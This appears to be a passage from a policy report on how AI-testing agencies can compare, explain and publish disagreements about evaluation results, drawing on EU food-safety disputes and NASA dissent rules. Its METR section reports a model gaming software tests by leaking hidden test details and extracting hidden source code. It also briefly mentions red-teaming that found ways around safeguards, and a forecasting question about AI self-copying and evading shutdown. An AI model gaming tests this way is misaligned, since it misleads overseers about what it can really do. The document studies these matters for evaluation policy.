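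People also disagreed with each other about whether an agent acts unsafely when it sends personal data to a doctor without anonymizing it, and whether unblocking a website is always unsafe. Sometimes the answer depended on the country. Canada's institute graded the Cantonese responses based on the situation of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. It found that a prompt about copying T.S. Eliot's "The Waste Land" no longer tested for copyright violation, because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada. An institute in a country that still protected the poem could have marked the same response as a failure.

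People can accept the same score and still disagree about what it means. On tasks involving sensitive information, one model had a pass rate 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian researchers thought this was because the model was worse at using tools in Farsi, so it often failed to carry out the harmful instructions. They expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved. An official could instead take the higher pass rate to mean that the model was safer in Farsi.

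The institutes' chapters also give different figures for one model's pass rate in English, with 57.1% in Canada's chapter and 60% in France's. Neither chapter explains the difference. One institute may have left out responses that the graders couldn't classify, which would raise the percentage without changing any grades.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating is especially hard for graders to deal with. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks than by any other public model it had tested with its usual harness.

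METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol sent in trial submissions containing code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

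| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as a failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as a success | Over 270 hours | None given |

All three estimates come from the same set of runs, so they don't differ because of luck. Two agencies could have received identical logs from METR, and one could have reported that the model could handle tasks of about a day and a half while the other reported nearly seven working weeks.

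An agency that wants to know whether a model can do long pieces of honest work can reasonably count cheating as a failure, because a model that steals the answer to a 40-hour task hasn't shown that it can do 40 hours of work. An agency worried about hacking might count it differently, because finding and exploiting a bug in the test environment is close to the skill it wants to measure. That agency would do better to record the cheating as evidence about hacking than to add it to a score for software work.

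Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. That's why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, based on other test scores OpenAI had shared with it and the long-term trend in AI progress. An agency without access to those scores might have been less sure, even if it agreed with METR about every run. METR also notes that the wording of the prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another agency might have seen less cheating.

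### What the network has agreed

The network that runs the joint exercises is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The UK became its coordinator around the time of a December 2025 meeting in San Diego, when the name was new, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

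In July 2026 the network published its first guidance on testing methods, aimed at outside organisations that test AI for governments and businesses (NAAIMES, 2026). UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes four parts. First, testers should define what they want to find out and choose benchmarks to match. Second, they should make results comparable, both in how the model produces its answers and how they score them. Third, they should refine their elicitation in several rounds. Fourth, they should keep proper logs and look for bugs.

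The three institutes would probably have avoided the mix-up over maths scores in 2024 if they had followed these practices. The guidance helps less with agents, or with responses that need human judgement. According to the Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), it covers automated evaluations, which score each item without a person deciding. The network plans to work on agents next. Guidance also can't make two agencies compare their results or explain a difference, which would take a formal procedure.

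Agencies can only compare results if more than one of them has run the test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) looked at what each member did in the three joint exercises and found that the institutes in charge also ran the models. In the third exercise, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud and graded responses in Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model. The United States isn't listed as a participant in the second or third exercise, although the third used a version of Cybench that the US testing centre had built.

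An institute that only grades responses can argue that a particular response was harmful, but it can't check whether a different test harness or more attempts would change the result. It may therefore have to accept the lead institute's number or object without having its own number.

### Three successes in ten attempts

Suppose an agency asks a model to break into a simulated company network ten times, and the model succeeds three times. The agency reports a success rate of 30%. A second agency looks at the same ten runs and reports that the model can break into the network, because an attacker could keep trying.

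The second agency calculated its 97% from the same 30% success rate. If each attempt has a 70% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3%, so at least one would succeed about 97% of the time. A minister might find "30%" reassuring and "97%" alarming, although both figures describe the same model and rest on the same evidence.

The 97% depends on two assumptions. One is that the attacker gets ten attempts, which is realistic if nobody notices the failures, but not if the first one sets off an alarm and the company shuts the attacker out. The other is that every attempt has the same chance of success. If the 30% were an average over ten different networks, the model might break into three of them every time and never break into the other seven, however many attempts it made.

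In the network's hacking tests, Model F succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others on 57% of the Intercode tasks, and Model E did so on 49%. On the rest, all ten of a model's attempts had the same result. An agency should therefore report results for each task as well as the average, so that readers can see where more attempts would help.

Now suppose that the second agency runs its own ten attempts, with the same model and setup, and the model succeeds six times. One agency has 30% and the other has 60%, which looks like a serious disagreement. But ten attempts reveal very little about the true success rate. A common way to express this is a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that should include the true rate about 95 times in 100. By the Wilson method, which works reasonably well for small samples, the intervals are:

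| Result | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 11–60% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31–83% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 22–40% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50–69% |

With ten attempts each, the intervals overlap between 31% and 60%, so a true success rate of 45% would fit both results. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two rates are the same, but the difference can be tested directly. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, shows that if the true rates were identical, the agencies would still get results at least this far apart about 37% of the time, so their findings may not actually conflict.

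The agencies haven't shown that they agree either, because with so few attempts the true rates could also be quite different. If each agency ran 100 attempts and got the same percentages as before, the intervals would no longer overlap, and chance would be a poor explanation for the difference.

The 97% is uncertain for the same reason. If the true success rate is 11%, at the bottom of the first interval, at least one of ten attempts succeeds only about 68% of the time. If it's 60%, at least one almost always does. The second agency should have reported something like "probably between two-thirds and nearly certain", which is less striking but still worrying.

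Seah and colleagues found that the uncertainty in their results fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. But their figures were averages over dozens of tasks. An agency that bases its conclusion on one simulated attack needs many more than five attempts, and each can take hours.

### When is a capability dangerous?

Agencies that agree on how often an AI system can break into a network may still disagree on how high that rate must be before they issue a warning, as the NSA and CISA could under Executive Order 14409. Some may consider the rate unimportant because human hackers could already break into the same network just as cheaply.

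To justify a threshold, an agency needs a risk model, which is an explanation of how the thing it measured could lead to harm. It might cover who would carry out the attack, how many attempts they could make, and what they could do once inside. According to UK AISI, the network's members and AI companies haven't settled whether evaluations should use risk models at all. Some tests, such as those on public benchmarks, don't measure a risk directly, so they may not need one. But a government that uses a score to decide whether an AI model is dangerous is relying on some risk model, even if nobody has written it down.

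France's testing institute recommends that evaluators first identify what decision a test will inform and which results would change the next step. If two agencies did this before they saw any results, they would find out if one planned to raise the alarm at 10% and the other at 50%. Once they have the results, it's much harder to tell whether an agency has a different threshold or just doesn't like the answer.

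### Telling noise, method and judgement apart

The two agencies that got three and six successes could find out why their results differ by checking the possible causes one at a time, starting with the easiest to check.

The two agencies should first ask whether chance could explain the difference. If their intervals are this wide, they need to run more attempts before they argue about anything else. If one agency then gets 30 successes in 100 attempts and the other gets 60, the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

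Next, they should exchange logs and grade each other's runs, which costs much less than running the model again. In this case, the second agency counted every run in which the model got into the network, while the first counted only those in which it also stole a file. Under the first agency's rule, the second agency's 60 successes fall to 45, so grading accounts for half of the 30-point difference. They should also check the logs for broken tasks and cheating, which could affect both results.

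To explain the rest of the difference, one agency has to repeat the test with the other's setup, changing one thing at a time so that it can tell which change mattered. The first agency finds that it had given the model a much smaller token budget. When it uses the second agency's budget, it gets 44 successes in 100. The results now match, so the agencies can jointly report that the model steals a file in about 45% of attempts with the large budget and 30% with the small one.

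If the agencies still disagree about whether the model is dangerous, the test isn't the cause, and each should say what result would change its mind. The agency that doesn't consider the model dangerous might say it would worry only above 50%, because defenders usually notice a failed attack and block the next one. The agencies could check that claim against records of real attacks. But if they agree about the defenders and one of them simply considers a 45% chance of a successful theft acceptable, they disagree about how much risk to tolerate.

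## How can agencies be made to settle or explain a dispute over method?

Two agencies that get different results from a test can usually find out why if they share their logs and repeat each other's work, but AI agencies have no duty to do this. European food law has imposed a similar duty on the EU's food safety authority since 2002.

### Article 30

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) advises the EU on risks in food. Because other public bodies often study the same substances, the EU's General Food Law, *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), has an article on "diverging scientific opinions".

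Under Article 30, EFSA must look out for possible conflicts between its opinions and those of other bodies that do similar work. When it spots one, it must contact the other body so that they can share all relevant information and identify the points in dispute. The two must then try to resolve them or, if they can't, publish a joint report on the disputed issues, the uncertainties in the data and the reasons for the disagreement, "including reasons related to methodological differences". If the other body is an EU agency or scientific committee, EFSA must also present the report to the Commission.

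The requirement to give reasons is recent and appears in the version of the law dated 1 January 2026. Under the old wording, which EFSA reproduced in its procedure for disputes with national bodies, agencies had to report only the contentious issues and the uncertainties. Two agencies could have reported that they disagreed about a mouse study without explaining why one of them trusted it.

In *Amendments of Jutta PAULUS related to 2023/0455(COD)*, Paulus, a member of the European Parliament, proposed giving the two bodies six months to produce the report, but the final text of Article 30 has no time limit. The article also has no rule for whom the Commission should believe. Under another article of the same law, in "exceptional circumstances of serious controversies or conflicting results", the Commission can ask EFSA to commission new studies to check the evidence.

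EFSA's scientific panels decide by majority but must record minority opinions. The regulation on the EU's scientific panel on AI doesn't require that panel to record them.

Agencies often reach agreement. The first four disputes in EFSA's *Cases of potential scientific divergence* arose between 2006 and 2014 and were with French and German bodies. The list marks three of them, over tallow, perchlorate and toxins from mould, as "solved", and the fourth, over bisphenol A, as "confirmed", meaning that the two sides still disagreed at the end.

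### Bisphenol A

Manufacturers have used bisphenol A (BPA) to make hard plastic bottles and the linings of food cans, and small amounts of it get into food. In 2015 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) set a temporary tolerable daily intake, an amount people should be able to consume daily for life without harm, of 4,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. In April 2023 EFSA cut the limit to 0.2 nanograms, a 20,000-fold reduction. Based on its older estimates of consumption, average consumers of every age might exceed the new limit by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

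EFSA's calculation started from a study of mice whose mothers had received BPA during pregnancy and nursing. The young mice had a higher percentage of Th17 cells, white blood cells involved in inflammation. EFSA estimated the dose that would raise this percentage by 40%, took the lower end of the uncertainty range, and converted it to a human dose of 8.2 nanograms per kilogram. It then divided by 50, the product of 2.5 for the remaining differences between mice and people, 10 for differences among people, and 2 for uncertainty about the evidence. The result was 0.164 nanograms per kilogram, which EFSA rounded to 0.2.

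The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had an interest in the result because BPA can leak into medicines from their packaging. It accepted that the Th17 cells had increased, but saw no evidence that the increase had made any animal ill. Toxicologists call such a change an intermediate endpoint, as distinct from an apical endpoint, which is the disease it might cause. Both agencies were willing in principle to use an intermediate endpoint. EFSA was satisfied if the evidence as a whole pointed to a causal link with disease, whereas the EMA wanted studies that demonstrated the link directly.

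Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) also thought the mouse study was unreliable. The researchers had kept the mice in cages made of polycarbonate, a plastic made from BPA, and had given them ordinary feed without testing it for BPA. The mice had therefore probably taken in more BPA than the researchers gave them, so nobody knew the real dose. In a large American study, rats received up to 125 million times EFSA's new limit every day for two years. Researchers checked for more than 530 possible effects on the immune system and found no harmful ones. EFSA replied that this study hadn't looked at Th17 cells in mice.

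BfR also objected to how EFSA had converted the mouse dose into a human one. EFSA relied on a study that had produced usable blood measurements from only one or two animals at a time, over a single hour. BfR preferred two other studies that had followed enough animals for 24 hours. It estimated that EFSA's choice of study alone had made the limit 10 to 100 times too low.

The dispute involved these numbers:

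| Body | Amount per kilogram of body weight per day | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EFSA, 2015 | 4,000 ng (temporary limit) | Kidney weight in mice |
| EFSA, 2023 | 0.2 ng | Th17 cells in mice |
| EMA, 2023 | No limit of its own; rejected the change from EFSA's 2015 limit | Wanted direct evidence of a link to disease |
| BfR, 2023 | 200 ng | Sperm count in rats |
| US Food and Drug Administration, 2024 | 5,000,000 ng (a dose with no observed harm in animals, not a limit for people) | Studies of several generations of rodents |

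BfR's limit was 1,000 times EFSA's. If BfR was right about how to convert doses from mice to people, the conversion accounts for a factor of 10 to 100. The choice of Th17 cells explains less than one might expect. According to *EFSA 2023 re-evaluation of the risk to public health from bisphenol A*, a discussion paper for the UK's Committee on Toxicity (COT) that doesn't represent the committee's views, EFSA also found effects on ovaries, sperm and uric acid at doses no more than seven times higher than for Th17 cells. If EFSA had ignored the Th17 cells and kept the rest of its method, its limit would still have been only about 1 nanogram. Much of the remaining gap came from differences in which studies each side trusted and how each allowed for uncertainty.

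### What the joint documents achieved

EFSA published its draft in December 2021, with an even lower limit of 0.04 nanograms. The EMA sent objections during the public consultation, which closed in February 2022, and BfR published its objections in *Draft Opinion on Bisphenol A* (2022). EFSA and the EMA met on 29 November 2022 but couldn't agree. Article 30, and a similar rule in the EMA's founding law, then required them to explain their disagreement in a joint document, EMA (2023).

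It runs to about eight pages and takes the disputed points in turn, giving each agency's position and its answer to the other. It is useful largely because it shows what each side concedes. The EMA doesn't dispute the increase in Th17 cells, and EFSA agrees that there is no direct causal link between those cells and one common type of allergy. The agencies also agree that the studies EFSA used on sperm and ovaries weren't standard fertility tests. The remaining disagreements are over how much evidence it takes to connect a change in an animal's cells with disease in people, and how to calculate a safe level of exposure.

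The agencies concluded that they couldn't agree on a limit because they had different purposes, methods and definitions of harm. This explanation was useful to at least one outside reader, the UK's COT, which also had to choose a limit. COT set the EMA's opinion aside because the EMA weighs the risks of a medicine against its benefits to patients, which COT doesn't do (COT, 2026). If the EMA had only announced that EFSA's limit was too low, COT would have found it harder to tell whether the objection applied to food.

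EFSA and BfR also had to write a joint document. COT considered both sides and chose BfR's limit of 200 nanograms. In *Position paper on bisphenol A*, it called BfR's approach "more scientifically robust" and criticised EFSA for mostly limiting its review to studies from a fixed period. Some academic scientists sided with EFSA, arguing that BfR and the US Food and Drug Administration gave too little weight to university research that doesn't follow the standard testing guidelines.

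The Commission also sided with EFSA. It proposed banning BPA in materials that touch food, and member states approved the ban, which took effect on 20 January 2025, according to the European Commission's *EU prohibition on the use and trade of Bisphenol A* (2025). Companies had 18 months to comply. The regulation's preamble, reproduced by Lexaris, cites EFSA's 2023 opinion and its 0.2-nanogram limit. Article 30 didn't require the Commission to answer the objections in the joint documents, although the same law includes a general principle that the public should learn how officials reached their decisions.

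In Britain, the Food Standards Agency also proposed a ban, even though its advisers had chosen a limit 1,000 times higher than the EU's. If people consume 100 to 1,000 times EFSA's limit, their intake is 10% to 100% of BfR's limit, which leaves little margin, so a regulator could reasonably want a ban under either number. The agencies may therefore have had less need to agree than they thought, and a joint document could usefully include a line on whether the disputed number would change the decision.

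### Glyphosate

Article 30 couldn't force a joint report in the better-known dispute over glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller. In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Eight months later EFSA concluded it was unlikely to cause cancer in people.

IARC and EFSA differed partly because IARC assesses hazard, while EFSA usually goes on to assess risk. Under the General Food Law, a hazard is something with the potential to cause harm, while a risk also depends on how likely and how severe the harm is. A bottle of bleach is a hazard wherever it stands, but the risk depends on who can reach it. IARC asks whether a substance can cause cancer at some level of exposure, and doesn't calculate how many people would get cancer from the residue on their food. EFSA had drawn the same distinction in its earlier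 dispute with the French agency Anses over BPA. According to FoodBev, EFSA said that Anses had only identified hazards, while EFSA had done a full risk assessment.

EFSA and IARC also disagreed about the hazard itself. EFSA didn't think glyphosate met the EU's criteria for a carcinogen at any dose. IARC relied on publicly available studies and considered the weedkillers that farmers spray, which contain other chemicals. EFSA also used unpublished studies from manufacturers and concentrated on glyphosate alone. A joint report could usefully have explained these differences, but Article 30 at the time covered only EU bodies and those of member states, and the EU can't compel IARC, an agency of the World Health Organization, to sign anything. The Commission renewed glyphosate's approval for five years in 2017 and for another ten in 2023.

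AI agencies can easily repeat this confusion between hazard and risk. Testing a model with its safeguards switched off measures something close to the hazard, while testing the public version comes closer to measuring the risk from ordinary users.

### An experiment in disagreeing about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran an adversarial collaboration between two groups who disagreed about whether AI could destroy humanity. The groups agreed on what question to answer, met for weeks and had access to the same evidence. They worked together to find out where they differed and what would change their minds.

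The institute had found large disagreements between specialists and generalist forecasters in a 2022 tournament. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the follow-up, which brought together 22 people in April and May 2023. The concerned group consisted of specialists, and most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. The median specialist spent 31 hours on reading and discussion, and the median superforecaster spent 80.

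Neither group had changed its view much by the end. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from about 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from about 0.1% to 0.12%.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers ought to change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers estimated that learning the answer would narrow the 20-point gap by about one percentage point.

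Simple arithmetic shows how such an important question can have so little effect. Suppose a worried forecaster at 20% thinks there is a 40% chance that the answer will be yes. A yes would raise her estimate to 26%, and a no would lower it to 16%. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 20%, as they must if she is consistent. A sceptic at 0.12% might rise to 1% after a yes. That would bring the sceptic closer to the forecaster's original 20%, but the gap between them would widen from about 20 points to 25 because the forecaster would have moved further in the same direction.

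The two groups disagreed much less about the distant future. When the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included other very bad outcomes, such as a major fall in population or widespread misery, the median estimates were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted the sceptics' estimate. Much of the original disagreement was apparently about how soon AI could do such damage and whether people would have time to stop it.

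The study was small, and the researchers chose participants because they disagreed with each other, so it can't show how often officials would change their minds. The forecasts are also more than three years old, and participants might give different ones today. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), a peer-reviewed version since published in *Risk Analysis*, describes the same experiment and shouldn't count as a second one.

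The sceptics and the concerned group had a problem similar to that of the EMA and EFSA. Both sides could accept the same fact and still disagree about how much it proved, because nobody had observed most of the steps between the fact and the harm. More data about the first step, whether on mouse cells or on a model's abilities, doesn't establish how much proof to demand for the later steps. Agencies should still collect the data, since it can settle some of the argument, but they shouldn't delay a report in the hope that one more test will produce agreement.

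### A joint document on an AI evaluation

In a hypothetical dispute, two agencies disagree about whether a new model would help amateurs grow a dangerous virus. The first asks the model questions about laboratory problems. The model gets 70% right, compared with 40% for trained virologists, so the agency wants to warn the government. The second gives harmless laboratory tasks to 40 novices. Six of the 20 who can use the model succeed, compared with four of the 20 who can't, so the agency sees no reason for alarm.

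In the terms of the BPA dispute, the first agency has used an intermediate endpoint and the second has come closer to an apical one. Their joint document could follow the EFSA–EMA model, with a few additions:

| Part | What the agencies would write in this case |
|---|---|
| What they tested | The exact version of the model, which safeguards were on, the dates, and the tools and time allowed |
| What they agree on | The model knows a great deal about laboratory work; neither agency found a fault in the other's scoring |
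| Results | 70% against 40% on the questions; 6 of 20 against 4 of 20 on the tasks, with the uncertainty in each |
| What they dispute | Whether good answers to questions are a reliable sign that novices would succeed |
| Each side's reasons | The first agency thinks the trial was too small to detect a real effect; the second thinks novices fail for lack of manual skill, which the model can't supply |
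| Evidence only one side has seen | The first agency's questions, which it keeps secret so that developers can't train models on them |
| What would settle it | A larger trial, with a result that each agency has named in advance as enough to change its mind |
| What depends on it | Whether the government should ask the developer for stronger safeguards now |
| When it expires | On a fixed date, or when the developer releases a new version |

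Each agency should write its own reasons, because the other side's paraphrase would probably make them sound weaker. The table would fit on a page or two, so a minister could read all of it.

The first agency has a point about the size of the trial, because chance could easily produce a difference between six and four successes. If the true success rates were 30% with the model and 20% without, the second agency would need about 300 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Recruiting and supervising 600 people in laboratories would take so long that the developer might well replace the model before the trial ended.

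### Why this is harder for AI

Bisphenol A has not changed since EFSA first set a limit for it in 2006, so the joint documents were still useful in 2023, when EFSA delivered the latest review, which the Commission had requested in 2016. AI developers release new models every few months, so even the six months that Paulus proposed would often be too long. AI agencies would need to publish within weeks and accept that some questions would stay open.

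The agencies wouldn't have to start the document again for each new model, though. The argument over whether test questions predict what novices can do will also apply to the next model, and may well apply to several after that. The agencies could keep that part, replace the results and note whether either side had changed its mind.

Confidentiality is more difficult. BfR could criticise the mouse study because the researchers had published it in detail, including a description of the cages. An AI agency may have tested an unreleased model under an agreement with the developer that doesn't allow it to share the logs, and a second agency can't check the results without them. Some details would also be dangerous to publish, such as the exact laboratory step at which the model was most helpful. The agencies could exchange this material in a confidential annex and publish the rest. But the developer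 would have to allow the exchange, so an agency should ask for permission before it starts testing, because a developer has less reason to agree once it knows that one of the results is unfavourable.

The most basic obstacle is that no law specifies which AI agencies must meet. EFSA must contact a body that contradicts it. The UK's AI Security Institute has no such duty toward the EU AI Office, nor does the NSA toward the Commerce Department's testing centre. Congress or the EU could create such a duty for the bodies under its authority. Agencies in different jurisdictions would be in the same position as EFSA and IARC, and each could decline to meet.

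The ten members of the international network for AI measurement could still promise to meet over disputes, without waiting for their parliaments to legislate. In addition to their founding laws, EFSA and the EMA have a memorandum of understanding that commits them to work together on differences of scientific opinion. A similar agreement between the network's members would be weaker than Article 30, but an agency that refused to explain a disagreement would be breaking its commitment.

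## How does a dissent disappear before publication, and what protects it?

A commitment to explain disagreements is worth little if someone can block the explanation's publication. Officials can shelve the whole report, a reviewer can delete the objection, or the organisers can exclude the objecting office from the meetings. The objector can also choose to keep quiet. Even if the full report includes the objection, the public summary can omit it, as the CIA's public paper on Iraq omitted the State Department's main dissent.

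Journalists and members of Congress have described several of these problems in American AI testing since 2024. Their accounts are mostly about whole reports and offices, because a single objection deleted from a draft leaves little trace.

### The red-teaming report

In October 2024, about 40 researchers at a conference in Arlington, Virginia, spent two days red-teaming AI systems, which means trying to make them misbehave. NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, ran the exercise with the AI safety company Humane Intelligence. The researchers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises a WIRED investigation.

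The organisers completed a report, but it still hadn't appeared the following summer. Several people told WIRED that officials had held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, which took office in January 2025. But a former NIST employee said it had been "very difficult" to release similar studies under President Biden too, and another theory is that the government had become more interested in weapons of mass destruction. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

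The report apparently included a disagreement about method. The researchers had used NIST's own framework of AI risks and reportedly found some of its categories too vague to be useful. In July 2025 the new administration called for more red-teaming and ordered changes to the same framework. NIST's staff could presumably consult the unpublished report when making the changes, but outside experts couldn't use it to check whether the new version fixed the faults.

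A right to a footnote wouldn't have helped here, because the footnote would have gone unpublished along with the report. A legal duty to publish, such as the one the defence act imposes on the Pentagon's steering committee, might have helped.

### A testing centre stops publishing

On 5 May 2026, CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give it early access to their models. The announcement disappeared from its website a few days later. Gold reported for CNN in *'It feels like early COVID'* that the White House had asked the centre to delete the announcement because it would conflict with an executive order that the president planned to sign. A source told Axios that the centre's staff got no explanation (*AI executive action stalled by infighting*, 2026). The White House and the Commerce Department declined to comment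 to Axios on the record.

No finding was lost in May, but in June officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop publishing assessments of AI models while the government put the new order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre kept testing models internally. A White House spokeswoman said the entire administration was "working closely together" and praised Cairncross's work, but her quoted remarks don't explain the halt.

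Some results are too dangerous to publish, but that doesn't justify halting all publication. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican who supports a large role for the NSA, asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible" and pointed out that its published work had exposed security flaws in Chinese models (Budd, 2026).

On 23 July, despite the halt, the centre published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 did much worse than the best American models at hacking, though it completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The assessment gives one set of results and doesn't mention any disagreement between the two institutes. Its publication is weak evidence of the centre's independence, because the administration had little reason to suppress an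 unflattering comparison of a Chinese model with American ones.

A published assessment can still leave a subject out. In August, Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, asked the Commerce Secretary why the centre's latest assessments of Chinese models reportedly no longer covered propaganda and censorship. Khanna (2026) noted that, under the administration's AI plan, the centre was supposed to study both and publish the results "as appropriate". Readers can't tell whether the centre dropped the tests, withheld the results, or couldn't agree on how to interpret them.

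The centre has also lacked a leader who could defend its findings. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over in April, and some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Since then NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has also run the centre. A permanent director might have more time to argue with the White House, but Burns's removal suggests the post offers little security.

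Outsiders also can't check whether the White House's new voluntary framework for testing frontier models has a procedure for disagreements. The White House finalised it in August but hadn't released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

### Not in the room

According to Gold, the White House also kept the centre out of meetings with other agencies. This may be worse for dissent than a ban on publishing, because an office that never sees the draft can't dissent from it, and any later objection counts only as outside criticism.

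A rule that lets every contributor print a dissent is easy to get around, because whoever organises the report can choose the contributors. Hindustan Times noted that the AI threats section of a White House national security memo in June mentioned security officials but not the centre. If the Super Intelligence Force writes its chapter on hacking with the NSA alone, the chapter may look unanimous even if CAISSI's tests contradict it. Congress could prevent this by naming the agencies that must see a draft. The force could also list the agencies it consulted, so readers would notice who was missing.

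### The case for working closer to the president

In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information, a White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI.

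The argument for closer ties has some force. The centre has a staff of roughly 30, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that the American system for vetting AI models has little influence over outcomes. The independence of the centre's reports matters little if nobody with power reads them. An evaluator who works for the president's science adviser could warn him about a dangerous model the same afternoon. Closer ties might also bring the centre more money, as supporters have argued.

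The choice of bosses partly supports the critics in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* who fear for the centre's independence. Cairncross reportedly helped to stop the centre publishing, and Kratsios co-chairs the president's science council, which is writing a report on AI's risks. An evaluator who thought the council had understated a danger would have to contradict her own boss. The informal arrangement that the Associated Press described in November also makes it harder to find out later who asked for a change. The White House didn't answer the Associated Press' specific questions about the centre, and said in a general statement that the president would ensure "continued U.S. leadership".

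Both sides could be right, since the centre may gain influence over decisions in private but lose the ability to disagree with them in public. No altered finding has come to light, but outsiders have little to check while the centre isn't publishing.

### What clearance can do to a text

Clearance can make a report more accurate, because a reviewer at another agency may spot an error. The reviewer may also know that a sentence would reveal a secret source. But clearance can also keep some of what the authors know out of the report. The best-documented cases of this involve older subjects than AI.

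In 2003, White House officials heavily edited the climate section of a draft Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) report on the state of the American environment. Agency staff warned in an internal memo that the edited section no longer represented the scientific consensus. The agency cut the section rather than fight for its own text or publish the edited version, and the report came out with almost nothing on climate. The public learned about the dispute because the memo and drafts leaked.

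EPA scientists weren't entitled to print their own version beside the White House's. If they had been, the reviewers would have gained less from their edits, because readers could have compared the two versions. A similar right would work for AI reports only if reviewers couldn't also edit the dissent. Reviewers would still need to remove classified or dangerous details, but they could mark each deletion and give the reason.

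### Why staff keep quiet

The two former officials who told the Associated Press about CAISSI's new reporting arrangement asked not to be named, to protect the people still working there. They had some reason for caution, because in July 2025 the EPA put about 140 employees on leave after they signed a public letter dissenting from the administration's policies.

People also keep quiet when nobody has threatened them. In January 2003, foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. NASA engineers wanted the Defense Department to photograph the wing in orbit, but managers refused. One of the engineers, Rodney Rocha, wrote an e-mail calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it to the managers, and later told investigators that he hadn't wanted to jump the chain of command. The foam had damaged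 the wing, and Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

In his draft, Rocha mentioned the NASA posters about speaking up if something wasn't safe. He knew he was supposed to object, but he had no routine way to take an objection to anyone above his managers.

### NASA's formal dissents

The board that investigated the accident criticised NASA for letting the shuttle programme control the funding of the people who were supposed to check its safety. NASA responded by giving authority over engineering and safety standards to specialists whose funding doesn't come from the project they are checking. It later did the same for health standards.

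It also created a procedure for disagreement. A team member who thinks a decision is wrong can accept it, disagree but support it anyway, or file a formal dissent. If she files one, this is what happens:

1. She and the people who disagree with her write down the facts they all accept, each side's position and reasons, and what each recommends.
2. They present this together to the next level of management. If there isn't time to write it all down, they can do it orally.
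3. The manager decides, records the decision, and tells the dissenter.
4. If she still thinks the decision is wrong, she can ask to take it up another level, and eventually to the head of NASA.

The first step resembles the joint document on bisphenol A, except that both sides work for the same organisation and someone must decide at the end. It also removes Rocha's problem, because the procedure includes taking a disagreement above one's manager.

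NASA's administrator can still overrule everyone. In June 2006 the agency's chief engineer and its head of safety opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because more foam might come off the tank, and they recorded their objections in the launch paperwork. The administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway, knowing who disagreed and why, and he had to defend the decision in public. The two officials didn't appeal, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew in July and landed safely, though that doesn't prove Griffin was right about the odds.

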